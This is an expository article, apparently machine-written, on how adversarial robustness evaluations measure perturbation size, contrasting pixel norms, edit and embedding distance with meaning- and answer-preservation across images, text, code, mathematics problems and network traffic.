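# Measuring perturbation size by meaning rather than surface distance in robustness evaluations

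## How a robustness claim depends on a measure of size

A robustness evaluation tests whether a machine-learning model still answers correctly when someone changes its inputs slightly. The evaluator starts from an input that the model handles correctly, such as a photograph of a panda that an image classifier labels "panda", and searches for a deliberate change, called a perturbation, that makes the model err. The evaluator limits the size of the perturbation beforehand, runs the search on hundreds or thousands of inputs, and counts the model's errors.

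The most familiar reason for running such tests is security, since spammers and malware authors already write inputs to defeat filters. Deliberate searches can also find rare errors that random testing misses. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs one time in a billion, whereas a deliberate search may find it directly. Some researchers also want to know how far machine perception differs from human perception, because changes that hardly affect a person can reduce an otherwise excellent classifier to guessing.

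### The form of the claim

Write x for the original input, x′ for an altered version, d(x, x′) for the size of the change between them, and ε for the largest size that the evaluator allows, which is the budget. A model is robust at x when the following holds:

> For every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, the model's output on x′ is correct.

The evaluator chooses both d and ε, and Carlini and colleagues stress that a good choice for one task may be a poor one for another. When every feature of the data is binary, it makes sense to count the features that changed. For malware, the size of the change may not matter, provided the altered program still does its damage. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, includes the norm and the radius (d and ε here) in the specification of robustness. A claim that a classifier is robust is incomplete unless it states both the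 norm and the radius.

The claim also depends on what "correct" means for x′, an input that nobody has labelled. The reference judge, usually a group of people and called the oracle in the papers, is supposed to decide the right answer. In practice, evaluators seldom consult the judge about x′. They reuse the answer for x, assuming that a change within the budget cannot have altered it. When this assumption holds, the perturbation is answer-preserving. Evaluators therefore use d in the formula both to limit what the attacker may do and to justify scoring the model against the answer for x.

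### From single inputs to scores

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model stays correct under every perturbation tried within the budget. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct inputs on which some allowed perturbation causes an error. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack then finds errors for 360 of those 900. Robust accuracy is 54% and the attack success rate is 40%. The two do not add up to 100% because the attack success rate leaves out the 100 images that the classifier got wrong before the attack.

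No one can try every perturbation of a photograph, so an attack gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, as the documentation of the public leaderboard *RobustBench* (2020) acknowledges. A better search can lower this bound but not raise it.

The fixed-budget evaluation described so far chooses ε, then looks for any error within it. A smallest-perturbation evaluation instead searches, for each input, for the nearest x′ on which the model errs. The evaluator may report the average or median of these distances, or use them to calculate robust accuracy at every budget, since robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs whose nearest error is farther away than ε. If four images have nearest errors at distances 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5, robust accuracy is 75% at a budget of 0.3, 50% at 0.5 and 25% at 1. Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives the robustness-perturbation curve, which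 starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and falls as the budget grows.

The curve matters because the curves of two models can cross. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that 12 of 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences gave results for only one budget, although a comparison can come out differently at a slightly larger or smaller ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues ranked 20 current classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, at ten budgets under one common pixel measure. Of the 20, 17 moved by at least five places somewhere along the range, which included budgets well away from the customary one. Under another pixel measure, they found only one pair of models whose order flipped beyond the customary budget.

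Adversarial training and certified guarantees, two techniques for making models robust, use the same distance measure d and budget ε as the evaluator. Adversarial training perturbs training examples within the budget to cause errors, then teaches the model to give the original answers anyway. A certified guarantee is a mathematical proof that no perturbation of a given input within the budget can make the model err. It covers only the inputs someone has checked.

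### Measures that disagree

Evaluators have four main ways of measuring size. Pixel norms, or Lp norms, combine the absolute differences between two images' pixel values into one number. L∞ is the largest difference, L1 is the sum of the differences, and L2 is the straight-line distance. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Embedding distance is the distance between the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a trained network assigns to two inputs. Human judgment means asking people how much the input has changed, or whether the correct answer has changed.

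Even a switch from one pixel norm to another can reorder models. Among the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Scionis and colleagues tested, the one they label C6 had undergone adversarial training against L∞ perturbations, and C8 against L1 perturbations. Their robust accuracies at the customary budgets were these:

| Measure and budget | C6 | C8 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | 66.7% | 35.7% |
| L2, 0.5 | 62.7% | 62.2% |
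| L1, 12 | 7.8% | 51.7% |

C6 and C8 are equally robust when measured by L2. C6 is nearly twice as robust as C8 by L∞, but has almost no robustness by L1.

L2 distance can rank two changes to an image in the opposite order from a person. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) changed a photograph labelled "tennis ball" in two ways. One change spread a nearly invisible disturbance over the image and had an L2 size of 24.3. The other removed the tennis ball, leaving a strawberry, and had an L2 size of 23.2. A person would call the removal much the larger change. An evaluator with an L2 budget of 24 would rule out the nearly invisible change, admit the removal, and mark the model wrong for no longer answering "tennis ball". Jacobsen and colleagues concede that the example is imperfect, because the original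 photograph contained both objects and its label was open to dispute.

Much the same happens with text. Take the sentence "The nurse gave the child 5 mg at noon" and a model that has to report the dose. Changing 5 to 50 inserts one character, while rewriting the sentence as "At noon the child received 5 mg from the nurse" takes many edits. The extra zero is therefore a much smaller change than the rewording when measured by edit distance. A parent would rank them the other way, and so would the reference judge, because only the extra zero changes the dose. Embedding distance could rank them either way, depending on the network that supplies the vectors. A network trained to group paraphrases may well place the reworded sentence close to the original, but it may also place the sentence with the tenfold dose close by, because nearly every word is the same.

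### Why researchers chose small changes

Interest in small changes goes back to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that image classifiers could fail on pictures that looked, to a person, identical to ones they had labelled correctly. If two pictures look the same to a person, the right label is the same for both, so the model's second answer is plainly an error. Researchers then used a small distance between images as a proxy for a person giving them the same label. This substitution is still routine. The introduction to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, moves directly from images that seem identical to the eye to images whose difference has a very small norm.

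For extremely small budgets, there is a good argument that perturbations leave the correct answer unchanged. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy reasoned that a classifier should not respond to a change too fine for the camera or the file format to record. An 8-bit image stores each pixel value in steps of 1/255 of the full range, so an L∞ change smaller than one step is answer-preserving almost by definition. But the customary L∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps, and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, researchers commonly allow 0.3 of the full range. The argument from precision does not cover budgets this large, so they need other evidence that the correct answer stays the same.

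Early researchers knew that the norms they used were proxies. According to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), the original work of Szegedy and colleagues derived no threshold and relied on a judgment that the changes were small enough. It also describes all the norms then in use, including its own, as proxies for whether a change is perceptible and whether it alters the class. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) wrote that the ideal measure would track how easily a human observer notices the change, and that researchers computed norms because they had no such measure.

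Evaluators kept using the norm as a stand-in because it was convenient. It lets them label an unlimited supply of new inputs without asking anyone, by giving each one the label of a nearby input that already has one. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe this as label propagation. The group, which included Goodfellow, also reports that the 2014 work had meant small-norm perturbations as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. By 2018, the best defences optimised directly for the chosen norm, and their gains did not extend to other kinds of change.

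### Which attackers need small changes

Much of this research was presented as security work. Well over fifty papers used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly drawn input, may perturb it by up to ε in some Lp norm, and wins if the model errs. Gilmer and colleagues asked whether any real attacker is bound by these rules. They looked for actual or plausible attacks and sorted them by what limits the attacker.

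Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to evade an automated copyright detector while keeping the match watchable. The viewers want the stream to get through, so they will tolerate cropping, added borders or a camera pointed at a television. A banned visitor trying to get past face recognition needs a disguise that does not alarm the guards, who have no "original" face to compare it with. Spammers only need to deliver their advertisement and malware authors only need a working program, and both can build the input from scratch. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with a fake face can use any input that can be physically made. Distance from a starting point is not the binding constraint for any of these people, and several of them have no starting point.

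Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case of an attacker who must make a change that nobody can detect. Subtlety often helps attackers deny what they did or continue for longer before being discovered, but those who cannot make an invisible change will settle for a visible one. In the literature's favourite example, an attacker misleads a self-driving car by faintly altering a stop sign, but a vandal can put a bag over the sign or knock it down instead.

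They tested the strongest MNIST defence of the time, which nobody had broken within its L∞ budget of 0.3, by altering only the background pixels and leaving every digit legible. Robust accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, typically within six attempts and with no knowledge of the model. Enlarging the budget would not fix the evaluation, because these perturbations are so large in every Lp norm that a budget that included them would also include pictures of other digits, to which the original labels would not apply.

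Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, however, defend small-norm tests while granting that the Lp setting matches real threats poorly. They argue that the setting is precise enough for someone to prove a claim wrong, and that a model that fails under such narrow limits will almost certainly fail under looser ones. Failing a small-norm test therefore suggests a general weakness in the model, but passing one does not show that it would stop the pirate or the spammer.

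Attacks on language models have mostly dropped the limit on perturbation size. A comparison in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists standardised constraints such as Lp norms for the earlier image research and none for attacks on language models. Someone trying to get forbidden instructions from a chatbot can type anything, and the evaluator judges the reply directly, so no measure of size is used. The position paper *Position* (2025) gives the loss of well-defined tasks as one reason progress has become harder to track. Evaluations that reword a question and expect the same answer still need grounds for treating the old answer as correct, and these usually come from a measure of size.

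## Four things a small change can mean

Evaluators who call a perturbation small may mean that nobody would notice it, that the input still means the same thing, that the correct answer is unchanged, or that the result does not look tampered with. These are separate properties, and checking them requires showing different material to different people.

| Property | Exact condition | Who can verify it |
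|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed | People who compare x and x′ cannot tell them apart more often than chance | Viewers or readers, given both inputs |
| Meaning-preserving | x′ says or shows the same thing as x, whatever the task | A competent reader or viewer, given both inputs |
| Answer-preserving | The correct answer for x is still correct for x′ | The reference judge, given x′ and the task |
| Looks unaltered | Nothing about x′ makes a person suspect that someone has changed it | A person who knows the setting, given x′ alone |

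Whether an input looks unaltered depends on where it appears. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that a sentence unremarkable in a kindergartner's homework might raise suspicion in an academic paper.

Image researchers could treat the four properties as one because a change that nobody notices usually has the other three as well. This reasoning rarely applies to text, because a reader who compares the two versions can see any edit apart from tricks such as look-alike characters. In their survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) note that NLP researchers typically require a change to preserve meaning rather than to be invisible.

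Even for images, we can assume that an imperceptible change preserves the correct answer only if people determine that answer by looking. If the task is to detect an invisible watermark in a photograph, a faint disturbance that erases the watermark changes the correct answer, though viewers can't see the difference.

### Changes that keep one property and lose another

Anyone who compared the inputs below with their originals would notice the change. On the other three properties they differ.

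| Change | Task | Meaning kept | Answer kept | Looks unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "why" becomes "wherefore" | Date the English | Yes | No | Not in a modern text |
| An irrelevant sentence joins a passage | Answer a question about the passage | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| A sticker appears on a stop sign | Read the sign | Yes | Yes | No |
| "film" becomes "flim" | Judge whether a review is favourable | Yes | Yes | No |
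| "5 mg" becomes "50 mg" | Report the dose | No | No | Usually |

Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing "why" with its old synonym "wherefore". The passage may keep its meaning, but a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English should now give it a different label. An evaluator who kept the old label would penalise the model for a correct answer.

Adding an irrelevant sentence has the reverse effect. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested programs that answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. One paragraph mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The paragraph now contains a new claim, but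 the correct answer is still Elway. A strong system of the time changed its answer from Elway to Jeff Dean.

To produce such sentences in bulk, they replaced names, numbers and adjectives in the question with related ones, invented an answer of the right type, and combined the two into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. An example was valid if a person reading the new paragraph would still give the original answer.

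The scores are F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between an answer and the correct one on a scale of 0 to 100. With one added sentence chosen at random, people's score fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. The sixteen systems had averaged 75.4 on the original paragraphs, and with the added sentence each scored between 30 and 56. When the attack used the most damaging of up to five sentences, the systems' average fell to 36.4 and people's score to 79.5. Jia and Liang attribute much of the larger human drop to this selection, since taking the worst of up to five attempts picks up ordinary slips. They also read 100 of the sentences that had fooled one system and found only one that contradicted the correct answer, where "Islamic" had replaced "Muslim". In another version of the attack, they added ten words of gibberish that no reader would take for part of the article. The gibberish did not affect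 the correct answer in any of the 100 cases they checked, yet the average score of four systems fell from 75.7 to 6.7.

Jia and Liang call the fault overstability, a name that describes how the systems handled meaning, because they treat an irrelevant sentence as if it were the relevant one. If the systems are judged by their answers instead, the same fault is over-sensitivity, because the output changed although the correct answer did not.

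### Why the answer decides what counts as an error

A model errs on x′ when its output differs from the correct answer for x′. This definition does not depend on whether the change goes unnoticed, avoids suspicion, or preserves meaning. Each of these properties can hold when the old answer is wrong for x′, and each can fail when the old answer is still right.

Wang and colleagues explicitly distinguish preserving the meaning from preserving the answer. Let y be the correct answer for x, and y′ the correct answer for x′. A perturbation is label-preserving (their term for answer-preserving) when y′ = y, and semantic-preserving (meaning-preserving) when x′ means the same as x. A perturbation that changes the meaning may keep the answer, as Jia and Liang's sentences do, or change it, in which case a robust model should output y′. Some later work also makes this distinction. *AIMO Interpretability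 Challenge* (2026), which describes a competition on olympiad-style mathematics problems, lists rewordings that preserve meaning separately from expert edits that need only preserve the answer.

Preserved meaning is still useful evidence that the correct answer hasn't changed. If the correct answer y is a function T of the input's meaning m(x), so that y = T(m(x)), then any x′ with m(x′) = m(x) has the same correct answer, y′ = y. The answer isn't a function of meaning alone when the task is to date a passage, because it also depends on word choice. In most other tasks, T ignores much of the meaning, so the answer can stay the same even when the meaning changes.

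Answer preservation depends on the task as well as the two inputs, so the same perturbation can preserve the answer for one task and change it for another. Changing 5 mg to 50 mg changes the answer to "What was the dose?" but not to "Who gave the medicine?" A sticker on a stop sign doesn't change what a driver must do, but it matters to a maintenance crew sorting photographs of signs that need cleaning. Misspelling "film" as "flim" should affect the output of a proofreading program but not that of a program that judges film reviews.

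The remaining properties help decide how much an error matters. In an example from Morris and colleagues, someone disguising a plagiarised paper needs sentences that stay grammatical. Viewers of a pirated boxing match, however, put up with visible changes. An error on gibberish still counts as a failure, even if no user ever types it.

### Programs and mathematics problems

For computer programs, researchers can define sameness exactly. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) counts two code repositories as equivalent if, on every possible input, they return the same value or raise the same exception, have the same effects outside the program, and either both halt or both run forever. The size of the change does not matter, and a single rewritten version may differ from the original in thousands of places.

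Program equivalence has an exact definition, but no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent. Researchers therefore start from rewriting rules meant to preserve behaviour, such as renaming a local variable or swapping the branches of an if-statement while reversing its condition. The literature review *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025) found that the vast majority of the studies it covered used rewrites of this kind. Even simple rules have exceptions. Changing a + b to b + a is safe for numbers but can change the result when the plus sign joins text, and renaming a variable can change the behaviour of a program that inspects its own variable names. Mahmud and colleagues applied 14 rules to three software projects and ran about 43,000 tests, all with the same outcome as before. They call this evidence rather than proof, since the tests do not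 cover every input.

They then gave 54 real software issues to coding agents, language models that can search and edit files and run commands. An agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so each agent worked 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. The success rate fell in 13 of 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark, and the fall was statistically significant in 6. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5, and three issues accounted for about two-thirds of it. These losses are modest, but the rewrites were random, and an attacker who searched for harmful ones could only do more damage.

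Equivalent code can still look strange. Some of the rules plant unused text or unreachable functions that contain words from the issue report, and these misled an agent that searched the code for one of those words. Another agent found the rewrites in the project's history and undid them before making its repair. Agents undid rewrites so often in trials that Mahmud and colleagues limited how many files the planted code could reach.

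A looser standard than equivalence is enough when the tests check only part of a program's behavior. In *HEJ-Robust*, Rabbi and Yang (2026) inserted a line that prints the word "log" into small Java programs containing bugs. Printing is an effect outside the program, so the new program is not equivalent to the original under the definition above. But the tests check only returned values, so the same repair is still correct. Rabbi and Yang list the insertion as semantics-preserving, though strictly it is only answer-preserving.

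Rabbi and Yang tested five small, older repair models and found that renaming one local variable at least halved the share of bugs fixed, from 24.8% to 12.3% for one model. Renaming a parameter, a variable that receives a function's input, lowered the same model's share only from 24.8% to 24.4%. Neither renaming changes what the program computes. They suggest that the models rely on patterns of names learned in training, but this does not explain why parameter names matter so much less.

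Consistent renaming works for mathematics as well. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) took 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition for university students and renamed the variables, using descriptive words, unrelated nouns, misleading terms or random letters. In one problem, the volume was named "surfacearea". Renaming preserves the problem by construction, so nobody has to check that it is still the same. Across 18 models, the median loss of accuracy was 2.1 points under the strongest kind of renaming. Yet the models missed a median of 40% of the problems they had solved in their original form. Both figures can hold only if the models also solved many renamed problems that they had missed before, so much of the 40% is probably variation between single attempts.

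Hao and colleagues also rewrote each problem to change the setting and the answer but keep the plan of the proof, and the median loss was 10.3 points. They call both sets of variants mathematically equivalent in their abstract, but only the renamed problems keep their answers. An error on a rewritten problem therefore shows that the model failed at a related problem, not that a harmless change caused the error.

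Restating a problem in other terms is harder to classify. In *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026), experts restated 30 problems this way. One original asks for a proof that the weighted averages of three points fill a certain triangle, and the restatement asks for a proof that the triangle is the smallest convex set containing those points. A mathematician would call these the same problem, but turning a proof of one into a proof of the other takes a standard fact about convex sets. Logical equivalence can't show that two problems are the same, because any two provable statements are logically equivalent, including 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's last theorem. The experts therefore had to judge whether both versions called for the same reasoning. Most models solved the originals substantially more often than the restatements, and some of that gap may come from the additional step a restatement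 can require.

### Data that people do not perceive

A record of network traffic is a row of features such as protocol, service and packet rate. People have no intuitive impression of such a record, as they do of a photograph, for a distance to approximate. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, argue that most Lp norms have no meaningful interpretation for this data because a step in one feature is not comparable to a step in another. They prefer to count how many features an attacker changes.

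They replace human perception with two requirements. The altered record has to describe traffic that could exist, or a defender could discard it. The traffic also has to remain an attack, because otherwise "malicious" is no longer the correct answer.

Network protocols limit what traffic can exist. TCP and UDP, for example, are two ways of sending data, and only TCP traffic can carry TCP flags. Sheatsley and colleagues learned such rules with an algorithm that starts from a large set of candidates and deletes each one that a genuine record breaks. The remaining rules hold for all the data, but they may also exclude legitimate traffic that the data did not contain. Up to 82% of the perturbed records that standard attacks produced broke the rules. Making the attacks follow the rules raised the models' accuracy by up to 34%. This figure counts every record that the procedure could not make compliant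 as a failed attack.

Replaying altered traffic and watching what it does is the direct way to find out whether it is still an attack. Datasets do not always include the original packets, so Sheatsley and colleagues kept every feature within the range observed for that type of attack. This check is weaker because features that are each in range can still combine into traffic that does no harm.

### The objection from tone and emphasis

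Ordinary language has no test suites or protocol rules, and some linguists doubt that it contains exact equivalents. *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice* (Edmonds and Hirst) argues that absolute synonymy is rare if it exists, because words that share a basic meaning differ in attitude, style and finer points of sense. "Thrifty" and "stingy" both describe someone who spends little, but only "thrifty" is a compliment. *What Is a Paraphrase?* (Bhagat and Hovy) notes that the logical definition of paraphrase requires strict equivalence, while linguists accept approximate equivalence, which is hard to define. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) quotes definitions that range from conveying the same meaning in different words to "talking about the same situation in a different way". If every rewording shifts tone or emphasis, none strictly preserves meaning, and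 a model that changes its output may be reacting to a real difference.

This is a good objection to the claim that a reworded input means exactly the same thing. It is much weaker against the claim that the correct answer stays the same, because the task determines which differences matter. An evaluator can swap "thrifty" and "stingy" if the question is whether the man spends much money, but not if it is whether the writer likes him, since the swap would change the answer. *SPARK* (2026), which presents a system that rewords programming tasks, judges each rewording by whether it preserves what a model needs to write correct code. On average, 96.4% of GPT-4o's rewordings met this standard, but few would have met one that required identical tone and emphasis.

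The reply works less well for tasks without a fixed answer. Wang and colleagues point out that robustness is less well defined when a model generates text, because the output and the reference are both open-ended. Suppose one person tells a chatbot "My employer let me go" and another writes "My employer threw me out", and both ask what to do next. The same rules on unemployment benefit apply to both, but a good adviser might ask only the angrier one whether the dismissal was fair. Before scoring the chatbot on this pair, an evaluator has to decide which parts of its answer should stay the same.

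## Pixel norms and what they miss

A computer stores a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph, as 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Researchers usually scale these values to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). Subtracting the original image from the altered one leaves a list of 3,072 differences, and a pixel norm turns that list into one size. Write δ for the list and d for its length. For any p of at least 1, the formula is:

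> ‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 or 2 gives L1 or L2. As p grows, the largest difference increasingly dominates the sum, and in the limit only that difference counts, which gives L∞. Researchers also use L0, the number of nonzero differences. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation does not change its L0 size. Some papers count changed pixels for L0 and others count changed values, so their figures can differ by a factor of three.

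### Two changes to one small image

Suppose an evaluator makes two separate changes to a 32 by 32 image. The first raises every value by 8/255. The second turns a black patch of 3 by 3 pixels white, which moves 27 values from 0 to 1.

| Norm | Every value raised by 8/255 | Black 3×3 patch turned white |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 3,072 values (1,024 pixels) | 27 values (9 pixels) |
| L1 | 96.4 | 27 |
| L2 | 1.74 | 5.20 |
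| L∞ | 0.031 | 1 |

The first result is very slightly brighter than the original, and a person would probably miss the difference without seeing the two side by side. The white square is obvious, though it seldom stops anyone from recognising a horse or a truck. The brightening is the smaller change under L2 and L∞, as it is to a viewer, but the larger one under L0 and L1.

The brightening just fits the customary L∞ budget for CIFAR-10, but it is about three and a half times the L2 budget and eight times the L1 budget. The white patch exceeds all three. An attacker with an L1 budget of 12 can turn four black pixels white, which people will notice, or change every value in the image by slightly less than 1/255, the size of one step in an 8-bit file.

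### How faint noise and a missing object come out the same size

The formula uses only the sizes of the differences, not their positions. Shuffling the 3,072 differences among the positions in the image leaves all four norms unchanged, provided the new values still lie between 0 and 1. Differences that erase a car's wheels therefore have the same norms as those differences scattered over the image as speckle.

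A limit on L2 size also lets an attacker make a stronger change by confining it to a smaller area. If k values each change by an amount a, the L2 size is a√k, so a change that covers one twenty-fifth of the picture can be five times as strong. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, moving every value by 0.06 gives an L2 size of about 23 and can look like faint grain. Moving only the values in a 45 by 45 patch, 4% of the picture, by 0.3 gives about the same L2 size but is enough to paint over a small object.

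This arithmetic explains how Jacobsen and colleagues could remove a tennis ball from an image with a smaller L2 change than their nearly invisible perturbation. Both changes were about eight times the usual ImageNet budget of 3.0, so an evaluation with that budget would exclude both. The example therefore shows a risk of larger budgets, but it is not evidence that published ImageNet scores include erased objects.

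L∞ handles this problem better. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for the closest pairs of MNIST digits with different labels, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. He compared these pairs with a 4 that anyone can still read under random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel. In L2, the noisy 4 was 4.8 from the original, while one 4 and one 9 were only 2.83 apart. In L∞, the noisy 4 was 0.3 from the original, and the closest pair of different digits was 0.76 apart. An L∞ limit caps the change to each pixel, so an attacker can't concentrate the perturbation in a few pixels to fully erase or draw a stroke. Goodfellow allows that L0 and L1 may do better on other examples, and he mainly discourages using L2. His comparison covers only pairs of existing digits, and Jacobsen and colleagues later altered some digits within an L∞ limit of 0.3 so that people read them differently.

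An L1 budget lets the attacker concentrate the change or spread it out. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, measured how much this freedom matters by keeping the L1 budget fixed and capping the change to any single value. In all 18 combinations of three attacks and six ordinary classifiers, some cap of 32/255 or lower left the attack with at least 95% of its uncapped success rate.

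They also compared capped and uncapped attacks at nearly equal L1 sizes. They measured how widely a perturbation spreads by dividing the square of its L1 size by the square of its L2 size. This ratio is 3,072 for the uniform brightening above and 27 for the white patch. With one attack on an ImageNet classifier, the cap raised the median ratio from 215 to 1,770 and reduced the median largest change from 0.457 to 0.016. L1 size alone would not distinguish these two sets of perturbations.

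### Small norms and what people see

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look similar to a person, because a pair can look similar when the norm is large and different when it is small.

The argument that a small norm isn't necessary for two images to look alike rests on shifted and rotated images. A norm compares values at the same position in each image, so a slight shift can change almost all of them. For example, if an image has black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, sliding it sideways by one pixel turns every black value white and every white value black. The L2 size of this change is 55.4, the largest possible at 32 by 32 pixels, yet a viewer sees the same stripes. The effect is smaller in real photographs, but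 Sharif and colleagues measured two slightly rotated or shifted CIFAR-10 images, a dog and a horse, and found that at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, with L2 sizes of at least 15.83 and L∞ sizes of at least 0.87.

These images came from *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), in which Engstrom, Tran and colleagues rotated images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height. They tried 775 combinations of angle and shift on each image and counted the model as wrong if any caused an error. Accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. A single random rotation and shift was much less harmful, but still lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 61%.

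Rotating an image cuts off its corners, so the models might have failed because part of the object was missing. Engstrom and colleagues checked this by adding a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view and training new models on the bordered images. Accuracy still fell to 7% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet. Viewers would notice a 30° tilt, but it doesn't change what the object is, so the original label still applies.

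Adversarial training against L∞ perturbations gave little protection. The CIFAR-10 model trained this way fell from 80% to 6% accuracy. On MNIST, the L∞-trained model fell to 1%, while an ordinary model kept 26%. Ranked by L∞ scores alone, the two MNIST models would have been in the opposite order.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that two images look alike when they are close enough in some Lp norm. They dispute only the converse, that images that look alike must be close in that norm. Sharif and colleagues tested how close images must be to look alike. They asked 399 people in the United States to label 25 images each, choosing from ten categories. One group saw original images. A second group saw images altered to fool a classifier without affecting people. A third saw images altered within similar limits to mislead people as well. No one saw two versions of the same image, so the researchers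 could infer that versions looked different when separate groups labeled them differently.

For L0, a member of the team edited MNIST digits by hand, changing as few pixels as possible while checking how the classifier responded. For L2 and L∞, the team used automated attacks on CIFAR-10 images and steered them with a formula called SSIM, which compares the local structure of two images. The attacks meant to spare people kept SSIM high, and those meant to mislead people kept it low. These are the shares of labels that people got right:

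| Norm and size of change | Original images | Attack on the classifier only | Attack on people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 result is the clearest. Changing about 35 of a digit's 784 pixels was enough to make people read it as another digit, with nearly as much confidence as people who saw the originals, so the correct answer had changed. The L2 and L∞ results are harder to interpret because people's confidence also fell, from over 4 to about 3 on a five-point scale. Many of those images had probably become hard to make out without looking like something else, and it is unclear how a classifier should label them.

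The perturbations in the study were large by today's standards. The L2 size of 6 is twelve times the customary CIFAR-10 budget, and the L∞ size of 0.1 is more than three times the customary 8/255. Sharif and colleagues chose the L2 size by trial because they found no published limit for what people can't see. They concede that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people, but add that they might also stop attacks from working on classifiers. That has not happened at today's smaller budgets, where attacks still find many errors. The study shows that a norm can be insufficient at sizes researchers were using or considering in 2018. It does not settle whether 8/255 is safe, nor does it show that earlier attacks misled people, which they were not designed to do.

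The two failures affect an evaluation differently. When a small norm is unnecessary, the evaluator leaves out harmless changes such as rotations, so the score doesn't measure robustness to them. When it is insufficient, a small change can alter the correct label, and the evaluator may mark a model wrong for giving the right answer. Goodfellow, who wanted norms only to pass a label to nearby images, cared about the second failure. He argued that norms were never meant to model human perception, and that ε should be as large as possible without changing the class, so that the test covers the most images.

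Sharif and colleagues considered replacing the norm with SSIM but found that it had the same two faults. A portrait before and after a face swap between the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig scored 0.95 out of 1, while the same portrait with and without added noise scored only 0.87. The horse and its slightly rotated copy scored 0.36.

Combining measures does not always correct their errors. Suppose two measures both wrongly exclude rotated images and wrongly admit images whose objects have been erased. Both errors will remain whether an evaluator requires an image to pass both measures or at least one.

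### Measuring a rotation in degrees

Another repair is to measure a transformation by its own settings. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, write the altered image as x′ = g(x, ε₁, …, ε_k), where g carries out the transformation and the ε's say how much of it to apply. The size of the change is the Lp norm of the settings:

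> d(x, x′) = ‖(ε₁, …, ε_k)‖ₚ

A rotation has one setting, its angle. A change of brightness and contrast has two, b for brightness and c for contrast, and replaces each pixel value v with (1 + c)v + b, clipped to the range 0 to 1. Ordinary pixel norms are a special case in which every pixel value has its own setting.

For colour, Mohapatra and colleagues place hue on a scale from 0 to 6 that runs once around the colour wheel. One unit turns pure red into yellow. For a 32 by 32 image that is entirely pure red, this change has an L2 size of 32, which is 64 times the customary budget, but a hue size of 1. Measuring in hue lets the evaluator set a limit that makes sense to a person, such as a hue rotation of 10°.

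The same idea makes proofs possible for these transformations. An evaluator can check every whole-pixel shift one by one, but angles are continuous, and a model that is right at 30° and at 30.00009° could still fail somewhere between them. Mohapatra and colleagues add layers in front of the network to convert a setting, such as an angle, into pixel values. Existing verification tools can then treat the angle as the input and check a whole range of angles at once.

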